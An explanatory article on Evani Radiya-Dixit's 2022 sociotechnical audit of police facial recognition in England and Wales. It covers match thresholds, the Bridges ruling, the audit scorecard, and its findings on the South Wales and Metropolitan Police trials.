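# Evani Radiya-Dixit's Sociotechnical Audit of Police Facial Recognition

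## What is police facial recognition, and what did the law require of it?

In October 2022, Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow at the University of Cambridge, published a tool that people outside the police can use to judge whether forces in England and Wales use facial recognition lawfully and ethically. In her report for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), she applied the tool to three police trials, and all three failed the audit. The audit is "sociotechnical" because it covers the law, people and institutions around the technology as well as the software.

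### How the software finds a match

Police facial recognition software compares a face with a watchlist of many stored faces to find out who someone is. Unlocking a phone is a simpler task, since the software checks one face against one stored face. The police software converts every picture on the watchlist into a template, an array of numbers representing the features of the face. When a camera captures a new face, the software isolates it from the background and computes its template. It then compares the new template with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.

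A higher score means a closer resemblance, but outsiders can learn little else from it. Manufacturers often calculate it with their own secret formulas, according to CDEI's *Snapshot Paper* (2020), an explainer from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the UK government. Someone therefore has to choose a match threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, while raising it misses more people who are on the watchlist. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but most systems let the police change it. Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019), in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the first judgment in the case described below, mentioned 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% as common targets for the false alarm rate.

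The choice of threshold can also affect some groups more than others. The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.55 in ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy cited research by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to argue that this threshold would have performed worse for Black people than for white people.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly wrong alerts, because so few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. In an invented example, cameras scan 50,000 faces, 10 of which belong to people on the watchlist. The system finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 49,990 faces, which is about 50. Officers therefore receive about 58 alerts, of which about 50 (86%) are wrong, even though the police force could truthfully report a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Overall accuracy is even less informative.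 The system classifies 99.9% of faces correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would score 99.98%.

Most alerts in real use in South Wales were also wrong. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) includes one officer's count of 290 alerts over about a year to June 2018, of which 82 were correct and 208 (72%) were wrong.

A wrong alert does not have to lead to a wrongful stop. In South Wales, an officer first compared the two pictures, and colleagues on the street intervened only if that officer believed they matched. How well this check protects people depends on training and the time available. CDEI also noted that people tend to be better at recognising faces from their own ethnic background.

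Police use the software in several ways. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and the software immediately compares each face with a watchlist. South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles, and their system could compare 50 faces a second with up to 2,000 watchlist images. In retrospective facial recognition, police compare an existing photograph or recording, such as a CCTV still of an unknown suspect, with a database. The South Wales custody database held about 500,000 pictures. In mobile phone, or operator-initiated, facial recognition, an officer uses an app to photograph a particular person and compare the picture with a watchlist. South Wales Police tried this between December 2021 and March 2022.

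Live use raises the most serious privacy problem because it processes the faces of thousands of people who are not suspected of anything, often without their knowledge. *Bridges* concerned only live use, so it did not directly settle how the law applies to retrospective or mobile phone searches.

### The law in 2022

Parliament had passed no statute dedicated to police facial recognition by 2022, and the government was still planning one in November 2026. Police relied instead on their common law powers and general legislation, as the civil liberties network INCLO has pointed out. The common law, which judges have developed case by case, gives police broad powers to prevent and detect crime, including by collecting and storing information. It does not let them enter a home or take a fingerprint by force, so Parliament legislated for those powers. Haddon-Cave and Swift held that scanning a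 face in the street involves no such physical intrusion and needs no new statutory power. By the time of the appeal, both sides accepted that the police had the power to deploy live facial recognition but disagreed about the limits on it.

Many of those limits come from the Human Rights Act 1998, which gives effect to the European Convention on Human Rights in UK law. Article 8 protects private and family life, Article 10 freedom of expression, and Article 11 freedom of assembly. None of the three is absolute. A public authority may interfere with private life under Article 8 if the interference passes two tests.

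The interference must be "in accordance with the law", which requires more than a basis in domestic law. The rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how they might be affected, and they must not give officials so much discretion that they can decide for themselves how far the power extends. Published local policies can count as "law", so the test does not always require an Act of Parliament.

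The interference must also be "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as public safety or preventing crime. Courts turn this into a test of proportionality with four parts:

- whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right
- whether the measure has a rational connection to that aim
- whether a less intrusive measure would have done the job
- whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community

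A court considers whether the interference was proportionate only after finding that it was in accordance with the law. A force with vague rules therefore acts unlawfully even if it uses facial recognition with restraint.

The Data Protection Act 2018 adds more specific duties. Using a face template to identify someone counts as "sensitive processing". Police may do this without the person's consent only if it is strictly necessary for law enforcement, it meets one of a list of further conditions, and the force has an appropriate policy document. Before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the force must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and the measures to address them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025), which enforces these rules, summarises the standard as lawful, fair and proportionate use.

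The public sector equality duty, set out in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It grew out of the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police. Because the duty concerns process, a force can breach it without discriminating against anyone, by failing to find out whether a new policy might discriminate.

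Police also had to take account of the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, issued under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. The version in force during *Bridges* called for human intervention before any decision that harms an individual, but breaching the Code did not by itself make anyone liable.

### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought his claim against South Wales Police in October 2018 with support from the campaign group Liberty. The force, which was leading the national trials of live facial recognition, deployed it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Bridges challenged the force's general use of the technology and two specific deployments.

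On 21 December 2017 the force parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area in Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm. The watchlists contained 919 people: one suspect in a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 others, effectively every suspect in the force's area. The software reported ten possible matches, of which eight were correct, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he saw no sign or other warning before he came within about three metres of the van.

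The second deployment took place on 27 March 2018 at a defence exhibition in Cardiff's Motorpoint Arena, while Bridges was protesting outside. People involved in earlier protests against the event had caused criminal damage and made two bomb hoax calls. The system produced one alert, which correctly identified a woman convicted of making a false bomb report the year before. Officers took no further action.

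South Wales Police had long since deleted the footage, so neither side could prove that the cameras had captured him. The force accepted that they had, so that the court could decide the legal questions.

Bridges lost in the High Court on every ground on 4 September 2019, but the judges, Haddon-Cave and Swift, accepted his argument that Article 8 applied, and that finding lasted. They reasoned that the software extracts a unique identifier from each face, much like a fingerprint, and that Article 8 applies even if the system deletes it almost at once. They rejected the police's comparison with ordinary street photography, which people expect and which does not normally interfere with private life.

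The judges nevertheless found the interference justified, because data protection law, the Code and the force's own policies together gave a sufficient legal framework, and the deployments were open, brief and limited in purpose. They also accepted the force's impact assessment. On the equality duty, they saw no firm evidence that the software discriminated, and thought that having an officer check each match was a safeguard in any case.

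On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed much of this, finding for Bridges on three of his five grounds. The barrister Hugh Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

His main victory was the ruling that the force's use of the system was not "in accordance with the law", because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One force document allowed watchlists to include "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police. The force's guidance on location was little more than a statement that it had used the system at all types of event. No policy required, for example, reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be there. The judges left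 open whether the remedy should be a national code or better local policies, but they said the rules should require the near-instant deletion of unmatched faces, not merely describe it.

The data protection impact assessment failed largely because the force had written it assuming that its use of the system complied with Article 8. The court found that it did not, so the assessment could not have dealt properly with the risks to people's rights. The judges thought some of the other criticisms of the assessment were unfair.

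The breach of the equality duty depended less on the court's other findings, and it has more bearing on how police buy technology. The court held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. The force had never checked for bias by race or sex, either directly or through an independent expert. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found that understandable, but the refusal did not excuse the force, which cannot delegate the duty. The force also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, which had found no bias, but that review covered only people who had triggered an alert. Without knowing the race and sex of everyone who walked past the cameras, nobody could work out whether the software flagged some groups too often. A human check did not satisfy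 the duty either, since people also misidentify faces.

Two grounds of appeal failed. One concerned the policy document required for sensitive processing. The High Court had declined to rule on it, and the appeal judges thought that reasonable because both deployments came before the 2018 Act took effect and the regulator had not yet issued guidance.

The other was proportionality. Bridges's lawyers argued that the High Court should have weighed the intrusion on everyone scanned, not just on him. The appeal judges answered that he had complained of the technology's use against himself, and that the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on him. They did not think these effects became weighty when added together.

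This part of the judgment helps the police most, but it is narrow. The court had already found the deployments unlawful, so it did not strictly need to decide the point. It also accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require weighing the effect on everyone, and it refused to consider what would follow if police connected the software to the country's wider CCTV network. The court found only that two short deployments were proportionate in their effect on one man, which does not establish that routine scanning of crowds would be proportionate.

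The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) records that South Wales Police did not seek to appeal. The ruling did not stop the force from using live facial recognition again under better rules.

Bridges had at first also relied on Articles 10 and 11, but he dropped that part of the claim, so neither court decided how scanning faces at a demonstration affects freedom of expression and assembly. Radiya-Dixit took up the question in her audit. At the audit's launch, transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), she said that using the system at a peaceful protest interferes with the right to assemble.

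## How does the audit work?

The audit centres on a scorecard, a list of questions that someone outside the police answers about a particular deployment of facial recognition. It covers any use of the technology to identify people, whether live, retrospective or by mobile phone. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Audit Scorecard* (2022), it should help people uncover risks and harms, check whether police comply with the law and national guidance, and inform policy and campaigning.

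### Where the standards come from

Radiya-Dixit developed the audit during a year at the Minderoo Centre, with a grant from the Rotary Foundation. She took her standards from UK statutes, court rulings such as *Bridges*, the recommendations of the Information Commissioner's Office and existing research. She also drew on the government's algorithmic transparency standard, a template for public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they use. More than 30 stakeholders in academia, government, civil society and policing gave her feedback.

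Police forces already had impact assessments and official guidance. At the launch, which the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy transcribed, Radiya-Dixit said these were often too broad for a specific technology. Many covered only the law, and they were often intended for the police.

The audit's standards differ in authority because they come from such mixed sources. A force that has not written a data protection impact assessment may have broken the law, while a force without an ethics committee has only fallen short of what many experts consider good practice.

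Radiya-Dixit intended the scorecard for regulators, policymakers and civil society groups, because she thought people independent of the police would be more impartial. A force that has already bought and announced a system has an interest in finding no problems with it. She still encouraged police to work through the questions themselves when considering whether to use the technology.

Fraser Sampson, a former police officer who was then the government-appointed Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, also saw a use for the scorecard inside police forces. He said people often defended a new technology with little more than a feeling that it was "all right", and that a list of challenging questions would make them test that feeling. Nour Haider, a legal officer at the campaign group Privacy International, wanted to apply the scorecard to surveillance of protests.

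An outside auditor may see only what the force has published. The Metropolitan Police told ITPro, in *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments*, that it would have welcomed a chance to speak to the researchers and share its latest data and legal framework.

### What the scorecard covers

The scorecard has four sections, on legal compliance, technical reliability, human decision-making, and expertise and oversight.

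To assess legal compliance, the auditor examines how the police show that they obey the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act. The auditor asks whether the force has adequately assessed the effect on human rights, whether its use of the technology follows data protection principles, and how that use affects the right to protest. Several of these answers depend partly on who is on the watchlist, since a search for people suspected of minor offences is harder to justify than a search for violent criminals. Haider also wanted auditors to ask where the watchlist pictures come from. They might show only people with convictions, or anyone the police have ever arrested, or they might come from the databases of the health service or the benefits department.

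The questions on technical reliability cover the software's accuracy, its fairness to different groups, and whether police follow sound practices when they use it. An auditor can't answer them with a single accuracy figure. *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald, 2023) describes the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the Metropolitan Police's system, which used more than 400 volunteers and 180,000 other face images. The software wrongly flagged 4 Black people when the match threshold was 0.6 and 22 when it was 0.56. It also recognised 91% of the Asian women on the test watchlist but only 83% of the Black women. Even knowing that the laboratory had tested the software, an auditor could not judge whether a deployment was fair without knowing which threshold the officers had chosen that day.

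The laboratory tested only the software, whereas the scorecard's section on human decision-making covers the officers who act on its suggestions. The auditor asks how officers review a possible match, how the force has trained them, and who is responsible for the harm if they stop the wrong person. Sadek and colleagues report a concern that officers may bring their own biases to a flagged picture. They also report the question of how confident officers would feel about overruling the software. Police can also use accurate software unfairly. In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy gave the example of a force that uses an accurate system disproportionately on people of colour, worsening over-policing.

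The questions on expertise and oversight concern scrutiny by an independent ethics committee, civil society and the wider community, especially the people the technology affects most. They include whether the force asked for the public's views before it began, and whether people with disabilities, or people who read little English, can understand the documents it publishes. Sampson added that an ethics committee needs a "so-what capability", the power to intervene and if necessary halt a deployment until the force produces better evidence.

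In October 2023, a year after the audit, the Metropolitan Police and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, held a workshop on how to evaluate facial recognition. In their report, Sadek and colleagues do not mention Radiya-Dixit's audit, but they conclude that neither a technical evaluation nor a purely legal one is enough to judge proportionality. This gives some support to the scorecard's breadth, though not to each of its questions.

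### Scoring one question

Suppose that an invented force, Eastmoor Police, has used live facial recognition twelve times in two years. An auditor would use public documents to determine whether an independent ethics committee with the right expertise has regularly overseen this use.

The auditor starts with the force's website, which has the committee's terms of reference, a list of its nine members and the minutes of six meetings. Four members work for the force. The other five are a councillor, a retired head teacher, a vicar, a computer scientist and a criminologist. None of them is a specialist in human rights or data protection law.

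Next, the auditor compares the minutes with the deployment dates. The committee discussed facial recognition at two of its six meetings, both after the first deployment. At one meeting, a member asked for figures on false alerts by ethnicity. The later minutes contain no reply, and under its terms of reference, the committee has no power to delay a deployment.

Eastmoor therefore falls short of the standard. It has a committee, but the committee lacks independent legal expertise, saw the technology late and could not stop its use. The auditor records the result and the documents behind it so that anyone, including the force, can challenge it. If Eastmoor then produced unpublished minutes showing that a human rights barrister had advised the committee from the start, the auditor would have to revise the result.

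Radiya-Dixit used similar evidence to judge the ethics body for South Wales Police's trials. She based her finding about its members' expertise on "the available meeting notes", according to her report as quoted in Biometric Update's *‘Minimum ethical and legal standards’ urged for UK facial recognition*.

The auditor has to use judgement at several points in the example. Another auditor might accept the criminologist as an expert on human rights, or think two discussions in two years were enough. Radiya-Dixit both designed the tool and applied it to the three trials, so we cannot tell from those results how often two auditors would agree.

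### Lessons for other auditors

In June 2023, Radiya-Dixit and Gina Neff, director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, presented a paper on the audit at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The abstract published by the centre offers other researchers lessons on how audits shift power, how to make them fit their context, how they reveal what is not transparent, and how they lead to accountability, and the audit itself provides an example of each.

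The audit shifts power by letting people outside the police choose the questions. When a police force commissions its own evaluation, it decides what to test and what to publish. With the scorecard, a campaign group can ask about redress or protest even if the force has shown no interest in them. The shift is only partial, because the force still holds most of the evidence.

The scorecard fits its context closely enough that nobody could simply reuse it abroad. At the launch Radiya-Dixit named three things that an auditor in another country would have to reconsider:

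- the law, since many of the questions come from UK statutes
- the structure of policing, since the questions about local ethics committees suit a country where policing is fairly decentralised
- the history and culture of policing, since British police disproportionately stop and search Black people, whereas in India religion or caste might matter more

An auditor could also start from rules that many countries share. INCLO's *Is the use of FRT by police in compliance* starts from international human rights law. Questions based on shared rules need less rewriting for each country, but they are less precise about what a particular police force has to do.

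In this audit, secrecy counts against a police force. If a force has tested its software for bias and kept the results secret, an outside auditor cannot tell whether the software is biased, but can still record that the force has not shown it to be fair.

Commercial auditors may treat such gaps more leniently. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms but lets auditors leave out anything they could not audit if they explain why. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that auditors may use this exemption to avoid difficult questions about a platform's effects on society.

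Accountability is the hardest of the four to achieve, since nothing obliges a police force to respond when outsiders say it has failed. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy suggested that campaigners could use the audit to gather evidence for strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits that aim to change policy as well as help the claimant. A court can rule on a breach of the equality duty, as it did in *Bridges*, but it is unlikely to intervene merely because a force's ethics committee lacks a data protection specialist.

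### Another meaning of "sociotechnical audit"

Lam, Pandit and colleagues used the term "sociotechnical audit" for a different method in *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023). In an ordinary algorithm audit, researchers vary a system's inputs and record the outputs. Lam and colleagues also experiment on users, changing how the algorithm behaves and measuring how the users respond.

They tried this on targeted advertising by swapping all the advertisements their participants saw online. They collected more than 500,000 advertisements and measured, among other things, how interested people said they were, what they clicked on and what they later recognised. Targeted advertisements performed better, but people began to get used to the substitutes within a week, which an audit of the targeting algorithm alone would have missed.

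An auditor using Radiya-Dixit's scorecard can find out whether a police force requires an officer to check each facial recognition match and has trained officers to do so. The audit does not test how often trained officers get it wrong. An experiment could test this by showing officers a mixture of correct and false matches and counting how many of the false ones they accepted. Her method also covers matters that such an experiment could not settle, such as whether a watchlist is lawful.

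### Could any deployment pass?

An audience member at the launch asked for an example of a use that would pass. Radiya-Dixit did not give one. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's transcript, she said that a use could potentially pass but that she was not sure whether current practice came close. She added that a pass would not settle whether to deploy the technology, because some risks lie outside the scorecard. For example, a system with good safeguards in Britain might be exported to a country without them, a risk Haider had raised earlier.

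Sampson thought that some uses of facial recognition had to be able to pass the audit, since otherwise it would be "a list of ideals we know are unattainable". He thought the technology, properly used, was perhaps the first real breakthrough in some areas of policing since DNA profiling. He said that people who would use such tools to look for their own missing children would expect the police to do the same, and that forces would soon have to explain why they had not.

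Haider saw the difficulty of passing as one of the audit's merits, because it shows how much police would have to do before anyone could call the technology lawful or ethical. She thought they were highly unlikely to manage it. She would restrict the technology to non-live comparisons of one face with one other, in a setting such as a police station. Her proposal does not answer Sampson, because the scorecard does not cover one-to-one checks.

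Many of the standards look attainable individually. A force can appoint a human rights lawyer to its ethics committee, consult residents before a trial and set up a way for people to complain. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have already met part of one standard by working with the National Physical Laboratory on tests of their systems, the results of which were published in 2023. The Minderoo Centre welcomed the tests but objected that they came after many deployments.

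Sampson's worry is more persuasive on proportionality. Some people think that scanning thousands of passers-by to find a few suspects is disproportionate whatever the safeguards. An auditor who holds that view will fail every live deployment, however good the paperwork. The same auditor would find it easier to pass an officer's use of facial recognition on a mobile phone to identify one person the officer already has good reason to stop.

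The overall verdict also depends on how an auditor combines the answers. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) calls the standards "minimum", which suggests that a force cannot make up for missing one by doing well on another. With a long list of questions, even a careful force would then probably fail at least one. The individual answers are therefore more informative than the verdict, especially since a failure could mean anything from an unlawful watchlist to a leaflet in too few languages.

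### Official audits and later research

The Information Commissioner's Office carried out its own audits of police facial recognition in 2025 and 2026. Its auditors have access inside the forces, so they can examine evidence that outsiders can't see. For example, they might get a clear answer from an unpublished bias test. As the regulator, the Office can also enforce the law it audits against.

The Information Commissioner's audits cover only data protection. They can cover bias, because the law requires fair processing, but they largely exclude freedom of assembly, the equality duty and the consultation of local communities. A force could therefore satisfy the Commissioner and still fail Radiya-Dixit's audit without either auditor having made a mistake. The official audits are better evidence of how a force handles data, while her scorecard covers more of the objections to the technology.

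Police and national security bodies can also use a 2023 framework by Janjeva, Calder and Oswald to judge how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy. Sadek and colleagues list its main factors, including the data, the uncertainty of the results, human inspection and the design of the algorithm. These factors overlap with the scorecard's questions on reliability and human review.

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, cites Radiya-Dixit's 2022 report as an example of a third-party audit, in which journalists, researchers or others examine an organisation with which they have no contract. It lists the report alongside Gender Shades, a 2018 project that found commercial face analysis software to be least accurate for darker-skinned women. The citation concerns who carried out the audit and is not an endorsement of its standards or results. AI Now also describes the report as an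 audit of London's live facial recognition, although two of the three trials were in South Wales.

Terzis and colleagues value that independence because companies that earn fees from the organisations they audit have a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. Academics and journalists do not have that reason, but their independent scrutiny may not last because they tend to move on to other projects, as visiting fellows do when their fellowships end. Terzis and colleagues also observe that the audit documents accompanying live facial recognition after *Bridges* followed no set standard. They think audits without a set standard can work for a public body, because a court can judge a one-off report on its merits.

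A common scorecard would make such reports easier to compare and let other people continue the work. It would also carry a risk that Terzis and colleagues see in commercial auditing, where firms prefer standard, repeatable checks to the slower work of understanding how a system affects society. For example, an auditor could confirm that an ethics committee exists without reading its minutes.

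## What did the audit find in the three police trials?

Radiya-Dixit applied her scorecard to South Wales Police's live trial (2017 to 2019), the Metropolitan Police's live trial (2016 to 2019), and South Wales Police's phone app trial (2021 to 2022). None of the three tested the part of the scorecard that covers retrospective searches. She found failings in privacy, discrimination, accountability and oversight, though the evidence was stronger for some than for others.

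### South Wales Police's live trial

Radiya-Dixit objected that this trial, with its 50 or so deployments, was too broad, much as the Court of Appeal had in *Bridges*.

The deployment at the Cardiff defence exhibition in March 2018 shows how broad a watchlist could be. According to the Court of Appeal, the force was looking for 514 people. Police had arrested six of them at the same event the year before. The others were 347 people wanted on warrants and 161 suspects, some linked only to minor offences. The force was therefore searching an event that attracted protesters for hundreds of people with no stated connection to it.

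Radiya-Dixit faulted the force for using the system at a peaceful protest. Interfering with freedom of assembly can be justified, and the police had some reason to expect trouble after the earlier bomb hoaxes. The cameras also pointed at the arena's entrance, not the protest. But Bridges's lawyers argued that the force had left freedom of assembly and expression out of its impact assessment. If they were right, the force had not weighed the effect on protesters before scanning them. The appeal judges did not rule on this because it fell outside the grounds of appeal.

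According to Radiya-Dixit, the force did not consult the public or civil society before the trial either. It told people about a decision it had already made, by advertising deployments on social media, putting large notices on its vans and handing out cards. The High Court credited it with "significant public engagement", but the appeal judges thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned never knew they had been.

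### The Metropolitan Police's live trial

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) deployed facial recognition ten times between August 2016 and February 2019. One deployment was at a Black Caribbean festival in 2017. Radiya-Dixit said at the audit's launch that police stopped many innocent people there because of false matches.

The watchlists ranged from 42 people to more than 2,400, according to *Metropolitan Police deploy NeoFace Watch*, a page by the supplier, NEC Software Solutions. *Face Recognition* (2024) describes a deployment near the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford on 28 June 2018. Over six hours, the system checked about 10,000 people against a watchlist of 486 wanted or missing people, chosen because of their links to the area, and raised five alerts. By the final deployments, the watchlist contained only people wanted for violent offences, according to a police statement in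 Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019).

The trial produced only ten correct identifications and eight arrests, and cost £240,000 in software and equipment, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*. The Met had no record of what it had spent on staff.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied the trial for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), which the Met commissioned and then criticised. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that only 8 of the 42 matches in the six deployments Fussey and Murray attended were correct. Thompson called the system "81 per cent inaccurate", which is the share of alerts that were wrong. The share of passers-by wrongly flagged was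 far smaller.

Radiya-Dixit mainly criticized the Met for withholding information from the public. The Met had evaluated its software for racial and gender bias but had not released the results. It had published some demographic data, but no breakdown of the people its officers stopped, searched or arrested after an alert, so outsiders could not check for racial profiling.

The missing breakdown may matter more than the unpublished evaluation, because a laboratory can test software years later, but nobody can easily reconstruct the ethnicity of people stopped in 2017 if officers did not record it. Quotations from the audit differ on whether they did. In the passage quoted by ITPro, the Met "did not record" the breakdown, while in the passage quoted in JURIST's *Cambridge report finds UK police use of facial recognition technology may breach*, it did not publish demographic data on arrests.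 If the Met holds the data, it could still release them.

### South Wales Police's phone app trial

The app trial ran from December 2021 to March 2022. An officer chooses whom to photograph, so the app does not scan a whole crowd. Radiya-Dixit objected mainly to the watchlist, which included custody photographs with no clear threshold for the seriousness of the offence. It also included people who had been arrested but never convicted, and she argued that the force was keeping their pictures unlawfully.

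That argument relies on the High Court's *R (RMC and FJ) v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (2012). RMC was a woman arrested in 2007 on suspicion of assaulting a community support officer who had stopped her cycling on the pavement. FJ was a boy arrested at 12 on suspicion of rape. Prosecutors decided not to charge RMC, and the police took no further action against FJ, but the Met refused to destroy their photographs.

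The judges held that keeping the pictures interfered with private life and was disproportionate. The Met's policy was to follow national guidance, which required police to keep pictures for at least six years and did not distinguish adequately between convicted and unconvicted people. The police would not have had to review RMC's case for ten years, and could have kept FJ's picture until he was 100. The court also thought keeping such pictures could be especially harmful to children.

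The court declared the policy unlawful but did not order the Met to delete the two photographs. It gave the force time to write a new policy and said that time should be measured "in months, not years". More than nine years later, the watchlist for South Wales Police's app trial included pictures of unconvicted people.

The judges ruled against the Met's policy but left open whether the Met could justify keeping the same photographs under a better one, so the ruling does not make every such picture unlawful. To show that South Wales Police was holding a particular picture unlawfully, an auditor would need to know which rules the force was applying and why it had kept that picture.

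Facial recognition strengthens the case against keeping these pictures. The Met's barrister had argued that the photographs were different from fingerprints, which police kept permanently and regularly processed by automated means. The court rejected that argument, and it would be even harder to make about photographs on a watchlist, because the software automatically compares them with each new face.

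### Did the police break the law?

The audit's conclusion on privacy is cautious. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy said the deployments "may have infringed" privacy because they might fail either of the two tests under Article 8. Some news reports were less careful. ITPro's headline used the word "unlawful" in quotation marks, and JURIST's opening sentence reported a claim that police had breached numerous obligations, although its headline said only that they "may" have.

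A court has ruled on only one of the three trials. In *Bridges*, it found South Wales Police's live trial unlawful on specific grounds. A court might or might not accept the audit's argument about the other two. Some of the audit's standards, including the equality duty, are legal requirements, contrary to what Tech Monitor told its readers.

The audit's doubt about necessity is harder to reconcile with *Bridges*, because the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the two Cardiff deployments were disproportionate. The High Court had noted that nobody was wrongly arrested and only Bridges had complained.

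However, the appeal judges did not consider every part of the proportionality test. Bridges's lawyers disputed only whether the police had struck a fair balance, so the judges did not examine whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, such as finding the same people by ordinary means. That question matters for both live trials because police found so few people in them. Radiya-Dixit could therefore reasonably doubt that the trials as a whole were necessary, but she had no ruling to support her, and the court had ruled the other way on two days of use in Cardiff.

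Neff went further than the audit's wording when she told Tech Monitor that "the level of accuracy achieved does not warrant the level of invasiveness". This judgement about proportionality depends heavily on how much weight a person gives to a scan that lasts less than a second.

In its reply to Tech Monitor, the Met said it had a firm legal basis, which the courts had examined closely and the Court of Appeal had recognised. That is true of the basic power to use the technology, but the same court found South Wales Police's rules too loose. The Met did not say in its reply whether its own rules during the trial had been any tighter.

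### Accountability and oversight

Radiya-Dixit also found that none of the deployments ensured a reliable human in the loop. The Met's trial provides some evidence for this. Thompson reported that officers wrongly stopped people after false matches, so the officers reviewing those matches had not caught the errors. A stop can be a reasonable way to check someone's identity, though, and is less serious than an arrest.

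People harmed by a mistake had no clear way to seek redress. The absence of complaints in Cardiff, which the High Court counted in the force's favour, is weak evidence that nobody had a grievance, because people cannot complain about a scan they do not know happened. Radiya-Dixit added that the forces' documents were not fully accessible to people with disabilities or available in the languages of immigrant communities.

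Radiya-Dixit found that the ethics body for South Wales Police's trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection. She also identified a lack of regular scrutiny of each trial by people independent of the police. The Home Secretary had set up a national Oversight and Advisory Board on police use of facial images, but it did not provide this scrutiny. Its members included representatives of the Information Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who brought some of the missing expertise, but also the police and the Home Office, and its job was to coordinate thinking across the country.

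### Is it fair to judge old trials by newer standards?

Both forces suggested that the audit described an earlier stage of their work. The Met told ITPro that it had held its trial to learn, before launching live facial recognition in January 2020 with public documents on law, data and equality. It said it continued to review the technology's "demographic performance". South Wales Police accepted that the 2020 ruling had identified areas for improvement and said it was testing changes in further deployments. Its assistant chief constable, Mark Travis, said the legal challenge had helped the force make its use of the technology "responsible, proportionate and fair".

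Most of the legal standards predated the trials. The Human Rights Act and the Equality Act were already in force, and *RMC* dated from 2012. The judges in *Bridges* decided what those Acts had required of South Wales Police in 2017 and 2018, and an auditor may apply the same reading to the Met's trial in the same years. The Data Protection Act 2018, however, took effect on 25 May 2018, partway through both live trials.

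The ethical standards are less settled. It seems harsh to blame officers in 2016 for not following recommendations that did not yet exist. But a trial that scans the public and leads to arrests affects people as much as routine use does, so a force running one should still ask who might be harmed. The objection about hindsight does not apply to the phone app trial, which began 16 months after the Court of Appeal's ruling.

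A better objection is that the audit's evidence was old. By October 2022, the Met had been using live facial recognition outside the trial for more than two years, and the audit did not score that use. Radiya-Dixit acknowledged in her report that there "have been improvements in how police use facial recognition", according to Biometric Update. Sampson told the launch audience that police proposing to use such technology still faced statistics four or five years old. He blamed the forces' own early experiments for damaging trust.

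### Was the software biased?

The audit found that the police had not openly tested whether the software was biased. It did not establish that the software was biased, and South Wales Police's own figures were not enough to settle the question. The officer whose review of 290 alerts featured in *Bridges* found that 66% of the 188 alerts for men and 82% of the 102 alerts for women were false. He thought there was no bias, and pointed out that many of the false alerts for women involved two faces on the watchlist with such generic features that they matched many people.

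The difference between 66% and 82% does not prove bias against women either. If few wanted women walked past the cameras, most alerts for women would be false even with software that worked equally well for both sexes. The figures are even less useful on race, because the officer classed about 98% of the people who triggered alerts as "white north European", which leaves about five alerts for everyone else.

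Better evidence came after the audit. In August 2021, a year after the *Bridges* ruling, the Home Office awarded the Met funding to test the accuracy and fairness of live, retrospective and phone-based facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) carried out the tests. The police's account, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), explains that the Met and South Wales Police already knew from tests by the US standards agency that their algorithm performed well, but wanted to know how it performed in police operations.

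According to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*, at a match threshold of 0.6 or above, the live system correctly recognised 89% of people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged 0.017% of other people, or about two in a crowd of 10,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at this setting, but a test with so few false alerts can easily miss a modest difference.

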